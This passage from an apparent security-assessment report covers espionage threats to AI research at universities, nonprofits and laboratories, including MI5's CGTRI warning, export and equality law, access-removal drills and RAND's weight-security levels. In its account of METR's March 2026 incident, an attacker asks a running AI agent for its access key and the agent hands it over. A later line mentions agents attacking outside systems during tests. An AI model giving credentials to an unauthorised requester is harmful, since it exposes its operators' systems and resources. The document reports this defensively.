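MI5 has warned researchers about China for years. In a joint address with the FBI in July 2022, MI5 told people working in AI and advanced research that the Chinese Communist Party was probably interested in their know-how. In April 2024 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, briefed the heads of the Russell Group, 24 leading British research universities. The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage* reports that ministers were then considering whether MI5 should vet key researchers in a small proportion of academic work. A secure portal, introduced with the briefing of early 2026, lets university leaders report suspicious approaches to the security services.

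On 30 September 2026 MI5 warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). It said the institute has "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security and exists mainly to fund academic research that improves the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 academics linked to British institutions had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages in ordinary files. This was the first such alert MI5 had published on its own, according to *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusation.

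The figure of more than 100 comes from MI5 alone, and outsiders cannot check it. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) states that the academics contributed unknowingly. But according to Stan, MI5 said only that many people had dealt with the institute in good faith, and that in some cases academics may not have known who was paying. Outlook India's *MI5 Warns UK Academics Over China Research Institute Linked To Espionage* adds that MI5 did not accuse all of them of a crime.

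People will find it harder to claim ignorance from now on. Under section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence by doing something they know, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service with activities related to the UK. Section 17 covers accepting a benefit, such as research funding, from such a service. *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that if a university commits an offence through a senior manager's neglect, section 35 can make that manager liable too. The firm sells advice on such matters, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

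Universities may still struggle to find out who pays for a project. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that tracing the original source of an overseas partner's money is very hard. A British researcher might work with a Chinese university without ever dealing with the institute funding the work.

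In CGTRI's method, as MI5 describes it, the researcher does the work willingly and may publish it, so nothing is stolen. But someone who tests AI safeguards for a laboratory by attacking them, and who also works on a project with hidden MSS funding, could pass on useful knowledge without breaking a rule or copying a file. An assessor should therefore ask the group to name the original funder of each overseas collaboration involving anyone who will use the model. If the group doesn't know, it can ask the British government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, which helps universities assess foreign partners. Until it has an answer, it can keep the people on that project away from the model.

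### What the Turing Institute and Coventry found

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has studied why academics so often fail to ask such questions. It published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* with academics from Cardiff in April 2025. The study found that awareness of the threat varies across universities and that researchers have little incentive to follow the government's guidance, according to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025).

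Academics need publications, and journals often reject papers submitted without data or code. The security guidance isn't binding, and getting advice takes time because so many government departments are involved. Researchers often have to judge for themselves how someone might misuse early results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports that poor funding and pay also tempt some researchers to accept money or jobs from dubious organisations. These findings describe habits and incentives, so a laboratory can't use them to estimate how often spies succeed.

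The study makes thirteen recommendations. Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*, ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* and TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* together describe most of them. The table groups the main proposals by who would have to act.

| Who would act | What the study proposes |
|---|---|
| Government departments and security agencies | Regular advice on high-risk foreign institutions; more money for the Research Collaboration Advice Team; declassified case studies; a classified map of university AI research; briefings for publishers |
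| Research funders | Grants for security work; standard grant conditions; help to keep AI researchers in academia |
| Universities | Accredited security training for new staff and postgraduate researchers, as a condition of grants; a shared record of checks on partners; committees that help researchers judge risks |
| Journals and publishers | A standard risk assessment before publication; less pressure to make everything public |

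An assessor can already use the universities' row to ask whether every member of the group has had the training, whether anyone at the university has checked this partner before, and where the record of that check is. The proposals for journals would have a greater downside, because other scientists use published data and code to find mistakes.

Researchers at Coventry University's Protective Security Lab interviewed British universities about real and near-miss incidents involving states, and published the accounts in February 2025 without naming the institutions. The incidents ranged from intrusions that only IT specialists could identify to problems with funding and informal collaborations. Anonymity probably made universities more willing to speak, and the accounts are useful for training. But outsiders can't check them, and because the researchers looked for incidents, the collection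 can't show how common such incidents are. Ashdown calls the report valuable but doubts that anonymous cases will persuade many academics.

### The China Initiative

The United States has tried prosecution on a larger scale. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Some cases involved hackers and company employees, but at universities prosecutors mostly accused researchers of hiding Chinese positions or funding from the US agencies that paid for their work. The table gives the outcomes of five prominent cases.

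| Researcher | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lying about a talent programme; tax offences | A jury convicted him in 2021; he received two days already served, home confinement and a fine |
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State | Hiding Chinese ties while using US health research grants | He pleaded guilty to making false statements and received 37 months in prison |
| Anming Hu, Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese post from NASA | The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in 2021 |
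| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, Kansas | Hiding a Chinese post from his university and US agencies | A jury convicted him on four counts; the trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024 |

In July 2021 prosecutors dropped cases against five visiting researchers whom they had accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military on visa forms. None of the five was charged with espionage or stealing secrets. Their cases resemble the one against Wang, which is a good reason not to treat his charge as proof.

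MIT Technology Review compiled 77 cases with 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Some of the others were still awaiting trial and some were in China, beyond the reach of US courts, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean that the rest were innocent. The academic cases are more informative, because most of the accused were in the United States and several of the cases failed in court.

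The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no evidence that bias drove the decisions to prosecute. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China.

### Nationality as a warning sign

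Nationality can be statistically related to spying and still be almost useless for picking out a spy. About 266,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States in the academic year 2024–25. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 200 of them work for an intelligence service. The chance that any one of them does is then

200 ÷ 266,000 ≈ 1 in 1,330.

A group that turned away every Chinese student would reject about 1,329 innocent people for each agent, even if agents were a hundred times rarer among students of other nationalities.

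Spies would concentrate on groups that have an unreleased model. The rate there might be 50 times higher, or about 1 in 27, though nobody knows the real figure. At 1 in 27, a laboratory would have good reason to protect its weights, although 26 of the 27 people would still be innocent. But an intelligence service that chooses its targets so carefully can also recruit an American postdoc with debts or a professor who wants a second research facility. Lieber, for example, was born in the United States. A rule based on passports would leave such people unexamined, and the service would then know whom to approach.

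Turning people away also shrinks the pool of capable researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those from China will since have become American citizens, but a group that excluded Chinese nationals would still lose a large share of the people able to do the work. A laboratory might then have a better-protected model but fewer outsiders able to find the model's faults.

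Yu Xie and colleagues tried to measure how the China Initiative affected scientists of Chinese origin by surveying 1,304 of them at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more willing to respond, and many who thought about leaving may not go. Ruixue Jia and colleagues avoided relying on survey answers by using the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States. They studied the investigations into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began in 2018. After the investigations began, scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The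 pandemic disrupted work with China in the same years, so the investigations may not explain the whole difference.

Suspicion can also weaken security directly. Coe argues in *Jacqui Smith's secret service* that questioning and over-reporting students and staff is the quickest way to destroy trust on a campus, and that nobody reports anything afterward. This matters most when police have visited a student's parents. Only the student can warn the group, and he or she will keep quiet if speaking up would probably mean losing a place on the project.

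### The security side's reply

People who work in security answer that court records miss most of the problem. NIH asked universities about some 250 scientists with possible undisclosed foreign ties, and more than 100 lost their jobs, usually without any criminal case. Prosecutors may also avoid a trial that would reveal how the government got its information. Universities also have reasons to keep quiet, and Ashdown writes that public reporting on incidents and near misses remains limited. He was more surprised that the Sheffield Hallam case became public than that it happened.

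This reply has some merit. The China Initiative's failures show that prosecutors brought weak cases, and we can't tell from them how many thefts went unnoticed. But most of what NIH found was undisclosed employment and funding, which breaks the rules and gives a foreign government some influence over a researcher, yet isn't evidence that anyone took secrets.

Ashdown also cites an analysis in which only a minority of academics thought research was under threat and most were largely satisfied with how they handled security. The analysts took this as a sign that officials exaggerate the danger, while Ashdown, who works for a security consultancy, thinks it suggests academics have not understood it. The survey doesn't show who is right, because academics would give the same answers whether they faced no threat or hadn't noticed one. Ashdown wants governments to publish cases with names attached,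 which would at least give both sides evidence to examine.

Some security officials also single out China, where a 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work and the government can put pressure on relatives at home. The German and Canadian governments have no comparable hold over their students. This difference is a reason to protect the student as well as the model. A research group can promise that anyone who reports pressure will keep their job, and can make sure that no single member is able to take the valuable files out. A government then has less to gain from threatening anyone in the group.

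Even Ashdown told The Record in 2024 that overly strict controls could undermine the research they are supposed to protect. On the public evidence, it is sensible to apply the same checks to everyone who will use the model, based on their jobs, funding and behaviour, and to consider citizenship where the law requires it.

### What a university can lawfully restrict

American export rules sometimes require universities to consider a person's nationality. If a university shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), which may need a licence depending on the technology and the country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or to people with refugee status or asylum.

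Most university research is exempt from these rules because it counts as fundamental research, meaning that the scientists intend to publish the results and the sponsors have placed no proprietary or security restrictions on them. The exemption covers the results but not any controlled technology the group is given to do the work. Planning to write a paper about an unreleased model therefore doesn't make the model exempt.

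The terms of access can also affect the exemption for fundamental research. A laboratory may review a draft to remove its own confidential information without ending the exemption. If the laboratory can veto the findings, as some evaluators' agreements allow, the research may no longer qualify. The university may then need a licence before foreign members of the research group can see any part of the work that involves controlled technology. Its export control office should read the agreement before the professor signs it.

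US export rules for model weights have been unstable. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The university should ask the laboratory to state in writing how current rules classify everything it intends to share.

Britain exempts basic scientific research from its export controls too, and has no general rule on deemed exports. It screens many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can get a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries don't need this approval. Approval means that officials raised no objection to a person and a research topic at the time, so it can't replace the group's own checks.

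Where export rules don't apply, discrimination law limits how a university can assess people. US civil rights law bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and bars universities that receive federal money from doing so against students. Immigration law also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination in hiring based on citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had made unlawful demands of non-citizens while checking its compliance with export rules.

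In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. The act permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but a laboratory's wish to keep its lead over a competitor would not qualify. A university could therefore break the law by complying with a laboratory's request that "no Chinese nationals" work on a project, even if the request is written into the contract.

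A university still has plenty of lawful options. It can limit the project to people who need the model for their work, require all of them to disclose outside jobs and funding, and exclude anyone who lies about either. It can set a minimum length of service, so that a visitor in his first week doesn't get the same access as a colleague of five years. US law also bars researchers in "malign" foreign talent programmes from working on federally funded projects, whatever their nationality. A laboratory can approve each person by name if it judges everyone on the same criteria.

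### The list of names and the same-day removal

These checks miss anyone the group has forgotten. The most useful test is to ask the head of the group to name everyone who can reach the model, its credentials or the room where people use it. The assessor then compares that list with the account records, shared folder members and door system.

| What a person can reach | Who may be missing from the list | What removal involves |
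|---|---|---|
| The model or its saved outputs | A collaborator at another university, a visitor who has gone home, a student using a colleague's login | Closing the person's account and folder access, and ending sessions that are still open |
| Passwords, keys and tokens | System administrators, anyone who can read the group's code, the owner of an old laptop | Replacing every key that the person could have copied |
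| The room | Cleaners, building staff, members of the group next door | Cancelling the door pass, and changing any code or lock that several people share |

A few names missing from a group's list of people with access need not disqualify the group if it can explain and correct the omissions. Cleaners have to enter rooms, and a group can manage that risk by locking screens and cupboards. It is more worrying if five people share one access key to the AI laboratory's service, because the group can't tell who used the key and can't remove one person without replacing it for the other four.

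The second half of the test is a drill in removing someone's access. In the morning, the assessor picks a person from the list and, with their agreement, asks the group to remove all their access by the end of the day. In the evening, the person tries the login, the shared folder, a session left open on a second laptop and the door. Changing a password often leaves open sessions working and does not affect the door, so the last two attempts may succeed when the group thinks it has finished. Visitors' access needs an end date from the start, since accounts that outlast a stay are a common weakness on campus.

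Staff and students have rights that universities must respect, so a disciplinary case may take months. The group should therefore agree beforehand that access to the model is separate from a person's job or degree, and that anyone, including the professor, can lose it immediately without being accused of anything. Someone must have the authority to remove access at any time, including weekends and holidays. With remote access, the laboratory can close the account itself, as long as somebody tells it that the person has left. With a hosted copy, the laboratory has to rely on the university to remove access. The group must also check the records for large transfers, because removing a person doesn't recover a file they have already copied.

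## How to check research nonprofits and policy institutes

A small nonprofit could run the same-day removal drill more easily than most universities. METR, for example, had about 30 staff in 2025, according to its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025). An assessor could talk to all of them in a few days. A nonprofit also has no students, and it can decide which computers its people use. METR manages its staff's computers and accepts logins to most of its services only from approved devices, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In the British government's survey, just a fifth of universities allowed access only from their own devices.

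A small staff also leaves fewer people to notice an intruder. The 2025 report lists METR's staff under leadership, research, engineering, policy and operations, with no separate security team, so the engineers monitored the systems. Universities do have security offices, though they may be overworked.

Many nonprofits have no computing centre of their own. METR runs its evaluation platform on servers rented from Amazon, uses Google for email and Slack for internal messages, and keeps its code on GitHub. Amazon guards the buildings and hardware, probably better than a charity could, and METR doesn't share storage with unrelated departments, as a university research group might. But METR still decides who can log in and which systems can be reached from the internet, and one wrong setting can expose a whole database. If a laboratory gave such a nonprofit a copy of a model to host, the weights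 would be in a rented cloud account, and the assessor would have to find out who administers it.

An evaluator may also work with several laboratories at once. METR receives model access and free usage from several AI companies, so a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them. METR reduces this risk by letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output. It also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". The codename helps if someone overhears a conversation, but an intruder who finds the access key could still identify the company, because the key works only with that company's service.

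### What evaluators and policy institutes hold

In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is data it has already published. The second is unpublished results about public models and the keys to those models. The third is the outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. The most sensitive is information about a laboratory's architecture, training methods, release dates or internal incidents.

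The list is simplified, but it doesn't include model weights, so the assessor's main concerns at an evaluator like METR are keys, transcripts and what the staff know.

The ranking matters for policy institutes too. Most of them can study regulation and company practice without access to an unreleased model. But a laboratory may tell a policy researcher about an internal incident or a planned release, which METR would put in its top category. An assessor who asks only about model access would miss this information, which the researcher may keep in ordinary email.

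### The 2020 alert to think tanks

Hackers targeted policy institutes long before these had anything to do with AI. In December 2020 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned of continuing intrusions into American think tanks in a joint alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Actors Targeting U.S. Think Tanks*. Security specialists use "advanced persistent threat" to mean a skilled group that stays in a network for a long time and usually works for a state. The intruders often chose people and organisations that work on international affairs or national security.

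Their methods were mostly simple. They sent deceptive messages to work and personal accounts, and they attacked internet-facing devices and the software that staff used to work from home. The agencies also published a long list of techniques, including changing a mailbox's permissions so that another account can read it. That gives an intruder much the same result as UNC6508's mail rule at the medical research university. The list draws partly on groups known for targeting think tanks, so it doesn't show that every technique worked against a think tank.

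The FBI and CISA described actual intrusions as well as attempts, but they didn't name the victims, quantify their losses or blame a particular country. A footnote cites a press report about attacks on European think tanks by Fancy Bear, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. That is not enough evidence to attribute the American intrusions to Russia.

An earlier FBI notice, from April 2020, traced such attacks back to at least 2014, according to Vumetric's *FBI and Homeland Security warn of APT attacks on US think tanks* (2020). Another copy of the same article adds that after a think tank removed intruders, they soon got back in and resumed copying. A nonprofit that has had a break-in should therefore be able to show that it replaced every password and key the intruder could have copied, and that it searched for other ways in.

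### The 2024 emails to AI experts

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint found a much smaller campaign, aimed at people who work on AI. The hackers wrote from a free email account and asked for help with an AI tool. The attached archive contained SugarGh0st, a program that records what the victim types and lets the hackers copy files and control the computer.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targeted individuals, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Its *Security Brief* describes the targets as American organisations in academia, private industry and government, which readers could mistake for evidence that hackers were attacking universities across the country.

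That organisation was almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails sent in the same month with the same malware. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed support and wrote to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI found that its filters had stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox. OpenAI says the attempts failed, though its filters would not have covered personal accounts.

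The hackers' link to China is less certain than the label "China-linked" suggests. Traces in the malware pointed to Chinese-speaking operators, and OpenAI refers to a "suspected China-based adversary". Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

The campaign is better evidence of how hackers pursue a laboratory than of how easily they enter a university or nonprofit. But an outside evaluator also has a direct connection to a laboratory, and its website may list staff by name. Almost all the email addresses the group used in this and earlier campaigns appeared to be public. A nonprofit that protects its work email can still have a key stolen if a researcher opens the attachment on a personal laptop.

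### Later campaigns

State-linked hackers were still targeting policy institutes in 2025. In July and August, a group emailed US government bodies, universities and think tanks that deal with economic relations with China. The hackers posed as the chair of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. Their program opened a remote connection through Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft tool that many programmers use every day, which made the traffic look less suspicious. Proofpoint identified the group as one that US indictments link to Chengdu 404, a Chinese contractor.

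In the same summer, other hackers posed as Iran specialists and wrote to more than 20 people at one American think tank, hoping to collect their passwords. Their methods overlapped with those of several Iranian groups, so Proofpoint did not attribute the campaign to any one of them. The two campaigns are good evidence that hackers remain interested in people who work on foreign policy, but they don't establish that the hackers took any research or were looking for AI models.

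In 2026, US prosecutors charged Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements. She has pleaded not guilty. According to CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.*, she allegedly first told federal agents that a think tank had sent her to collect information, and later said that the request came from Chinese intelligence officers. The think tank was allegedly a cover story, so the case doesn't show that anyone stole from a policy institute.

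### METR's two incidents in 2026

The most informative case for an assessor involves apparent criminals. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had put the server online behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for hastily written AI apps. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent supplied it. They also added a key that let them return to the server, and spent three weeks using AI models on METR's credits. The usage was worth about $600,000, but the AI company had given METR the credits for free.

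METR says its staff took so long to notice the activity because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing and produce strange error messages. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so it received no bill that could have alerted staff, and the company offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. A spy who wanted a few hundred answers from an unreleased model would use far less computing and be harder to spot.

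The theft came only weeks after METR published a description of its security controls, which include hardware-backed logins, managed computers and central monitoring. Those controls did not cover the researcher's personal server. But METR's separation between projects meant that this researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the stolen key gave access only to models that any customer could use.

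In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. METR saw them try passwords stolen elsewhere, scan newly launched services and send deceptive emails to staff, often using AI agents to search. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

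During the same period, a bug in a METR website where the public can read test transcripts let outsiders reach unpublished results in part of a database. The database also held some outputs from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tested the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

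METR had taken the faulty service offline at the start of the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An outside security company, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft. METR also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes they requested. Even so, the account is unusually useful because it includes embarrassing details. Other evaluators may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, so METR's disclosure is a poor reason to rank it below them.

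METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. It has also moved its public websites to a separate system so a mistake there can't expose internal data. These intrusions differ from the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests.

### What evaluators publish about their security

METR gives the most detail. It has six levels of confidentiality, and its rules cover accidental disclosures as well as computer security. Staff learn, for example, that a meeting's title can appear on the screen outside the room, and that betting on a public prediction market can reveal what they know. New employees practise answering awkward questions about unreleased models. METR also checks applicants' backgrounds and references.

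METR's software passes a security alert to someone more senior if nobody resolves it within 12 hours. A spy could copy a large set of transcripts long before then, so an assessor should ask who responds to alerts at night.

Apollo Research (2026), formerly a nonprofit evaluator, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public purpose. The future of the old nonprofit was still unsettled at the time. A laboratory with an older agreement should check which of the two organizations now holds its data and is responsible for it.

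Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes general controls such as logging, email protection and limits on who sees sensitive work. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify lowering it. Apollo described its security strategy as "aligned with" two common standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It was still working towards certification, so this was its own judgement, and an assessor should ask whether an auditor has since confirmed it.

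Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems with harmful aims, advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on audits of AI companies. METR's documents don't provide evidence about either organisation, so an assessor should ask each for its own documents.

### What laboratories require

Laboratories have no common security standard for outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues found that access decisions were ad hoc and security expectations inconsistent. A nonprofit that one laboratory has approved may never have answered the questions another would ask.

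Hurel and colleagues propose a mandatory security assessment before an evaluator gets access. They would also require logins that expire automatically, secure storage for transcripts, deletion of data after the project, and prompt notice of any breach. These are proposals, so an assessor can't assume that an existing agreement contains them. The paper makes the laboratory and the evaluator jointly responsible for most of the procedural and contractual measures. The March theft supports sharing responsibility, since METR lost the key but only the AI company could have offered a spending limit.

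### What a certificate attests

Evaluators often answer questions about security by showing a certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an organisation describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on them using criteria set by the American accountants' association. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation lists its risks, chooses controls and reviews them regularly, and a certification body checks that it does so.

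| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The controls had a suitable design on one date | Whether they worked in practice |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls also worked when auditors tested them over a period, often 6 to 12 months | Systems outside the audit |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The organisation has a working process for managing risks in the area it names | How well each control would stop a skilled attacker |
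| Penetration test | What hired testers could break into in the time they had | What a better attacker could do with more time |

METR has a SOC 2 Type 1 report for 1 August 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed, provided that they operated effectively. The audit covered METR's main evaluation platform but not the areas where developers experiment or Amazon's controls. The personal server in the March theft was not part of the audited platform. A visitor who saw only "SOC 2" on METR's website would not know any of this.

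The full report also states that METR allowed three days to close a departing employee's accounts, which is too slow for someone who has just become a threat. METR kept security records for at least a year, with three months readily available. If it kept them for only a year, they would not reach back to the start of an intrusion as long as UNC6508's.

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 shows that an organisation could resist a foreign intelligence service. Auditors read policies, interview staff and check samples of records, and the organisation chooses much of what the audit covers. They don't test it against methods such a service might use, such as spending a year trying to recruit an employee or buying a software flaw that nobody else knows about.

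Certificates are still worth having, but they are only part of an assessment. Many of the known campaigns began with a deceptive email or a stolen password, and the ordinary controls that auditors look for make those methods less likely to work. A state that has to use a harder method may pick another target.

### Documents and tests that tell more

An assessor can learn more from the following:

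- **The full audit report.** It should come with a diagram that marks where the laboratory's keys and transcripts are. Anything outside the audited area needs a separate check.
- **A list of every key that opens a laboratory's service.** The list should give the holder, the machine, the models the key opens and the date it expires. The laboratory can compare it with its own record of the keys it has issued and the addresses that use them.
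- **The latest penetration test.** The useful version starts with one stolen staff login and tries to reach another project's transcripts. The assessor should also see proof that the organisation repaired what the testers found.
- **A decoy key.** With the director's consent, the assessor places a harmless key on a staff server and later uses it from an unfamiliar address. The time until someone phones to ask about it is a better measure of monitoring than a written policy.
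- **A search of the public websites.** An outside tester looks for forgotten apps, including ones that staff have put on personal servers, and checks whether any of them leads to unpublished data.
- **A call at the weekend.** The assessor reports a pretend theft on a Saturday night and asks the organisation to cancel one laboratory's keys. In an organisation of 30 people, the only person who knows how may be on a plane.

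A policy institute without model access can skip the tests that involve keys. It should instead show where staff keep confidential briefings, who can open them, and whether copies remain in email after the work is finished.

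## How AI laboratories fare on the same checks

If spies can already steal model weights from a laboratory itself, turning away outside researchers protects the weights less than it seems to. An assessor therefore needs to know how laboratories perform on network, computing and personnel security. Much of the public evidence comes from court cases, press reports and the companies' own admissions.

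### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard is a set of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths, and used the answers to draw up the levels. Each level includes everything in the level below.

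| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | A second login step, regular updates, basic training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software that makes copying them hard, decoys |
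| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network (except for public use), supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 also includes NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind the two university settlements, but as one of dozens of requirements, so a university could meet that standard fully and still fall short of SL3. SL4 is the first level aimed at state-sponsored groups.

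In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by counting thefts.

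### How many people can reach the weights

RAND advises laboratories to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some of its experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

The more employees a laboratory has to trust, the greater the chance that at least one will help a spy, just as a research group's risk grows with its number of passwords. If each person independently had a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of helping a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent for 1,000 people and 3 per cent for 30. The real figures are unknown, and a spy service would put more effort into each person if there were fewer to target.

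RAND proposes avoiding the dispute by letting employees use the weights without being able to copy them. A researcher might run or fine-tune the model through a program that has no command for downloading the weights. This works much like remote access, except that the researcher is inside the company. A laboratory could then have hundreds of people working on a model but only a few who could copy its weights.

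Outsiders seldom learn how many people have access to a laboratory's models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that laboratories count the employees and contractors who can query a model, fine-tune it or access its weights, including the weights of older models that are still powerful. It also recommends counting everyone who can use a version with weakened safeguards. Most of this information would go to regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider. That is sensible, but it leaves a university with no public figure to compare itself with. An assessor who works for a laboratory can ask its security team.

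### What laboratories claim to have reached

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published safety policies of twelve companies and lists measures to protect model weights among the common elements. These policies describe what a company intends to do at various levels of risk, so they are weak evidence of what it has done.

Anthropic has been more specific about its security than most laboratories. In May 2025 it began applying its ASL-3 security standard, which includes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that two people approve access to them. Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales. Anthropic's standard is meant to stop most attackers, but it excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance by recruiting an employee. In a risk report of February 2026, which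 Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

This admission is good evidence because it is against the company's interest. It also means a laboratory with a security department and a published standard doesn't claim to pass the test some people would set for a university.

Outside commentators have been harsher. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written in 2025, describes Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, but finds its plan unconvincing without more detail. Google DeepMind planned for at most SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. The article considers SL3 appropriate for the models of the time, mainly to stop criminals from stealing and publishing them. Anthropic has since rewritten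 its policy, so the comparison may be out of date.

Some evidence suggests that the hardest work remains undone. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts, who consistently reported that states were targeting American AI. The experts' ten most important tasks included confidential computing and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights. RAND had recommended work on both two years earlier. Gekker and colleagues also conclude that no single company can handle the threat from states. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this at length, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

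Laboratories have also had little time to build up their defences. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalls that he and one colleague, both working part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. The company has grown enormously since, so his account is weak evidence about its security today, but it is a reason to doubt that laboratories are much more experienced in security than universities.

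### Intrusions into company networks

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

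The theft therefore stayed out of the public record for more than a year. Such silence makes break-ins at laboratories as hard to count as those at universities. A company may also be wrong when it concludes that a hacker is not working for a government, and outsiders cannot check.

Microsoft's case involved a state more clearly. Microsoft develops AI models and has run much of OpenAI's computing. In late November 2023, hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that had no second login step. From there they reached a small share of the company's email accounts, including those of senior managers and security staff. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and blamed Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March it said the hackers had used information from the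 emails to access some of its source code and internal systems.

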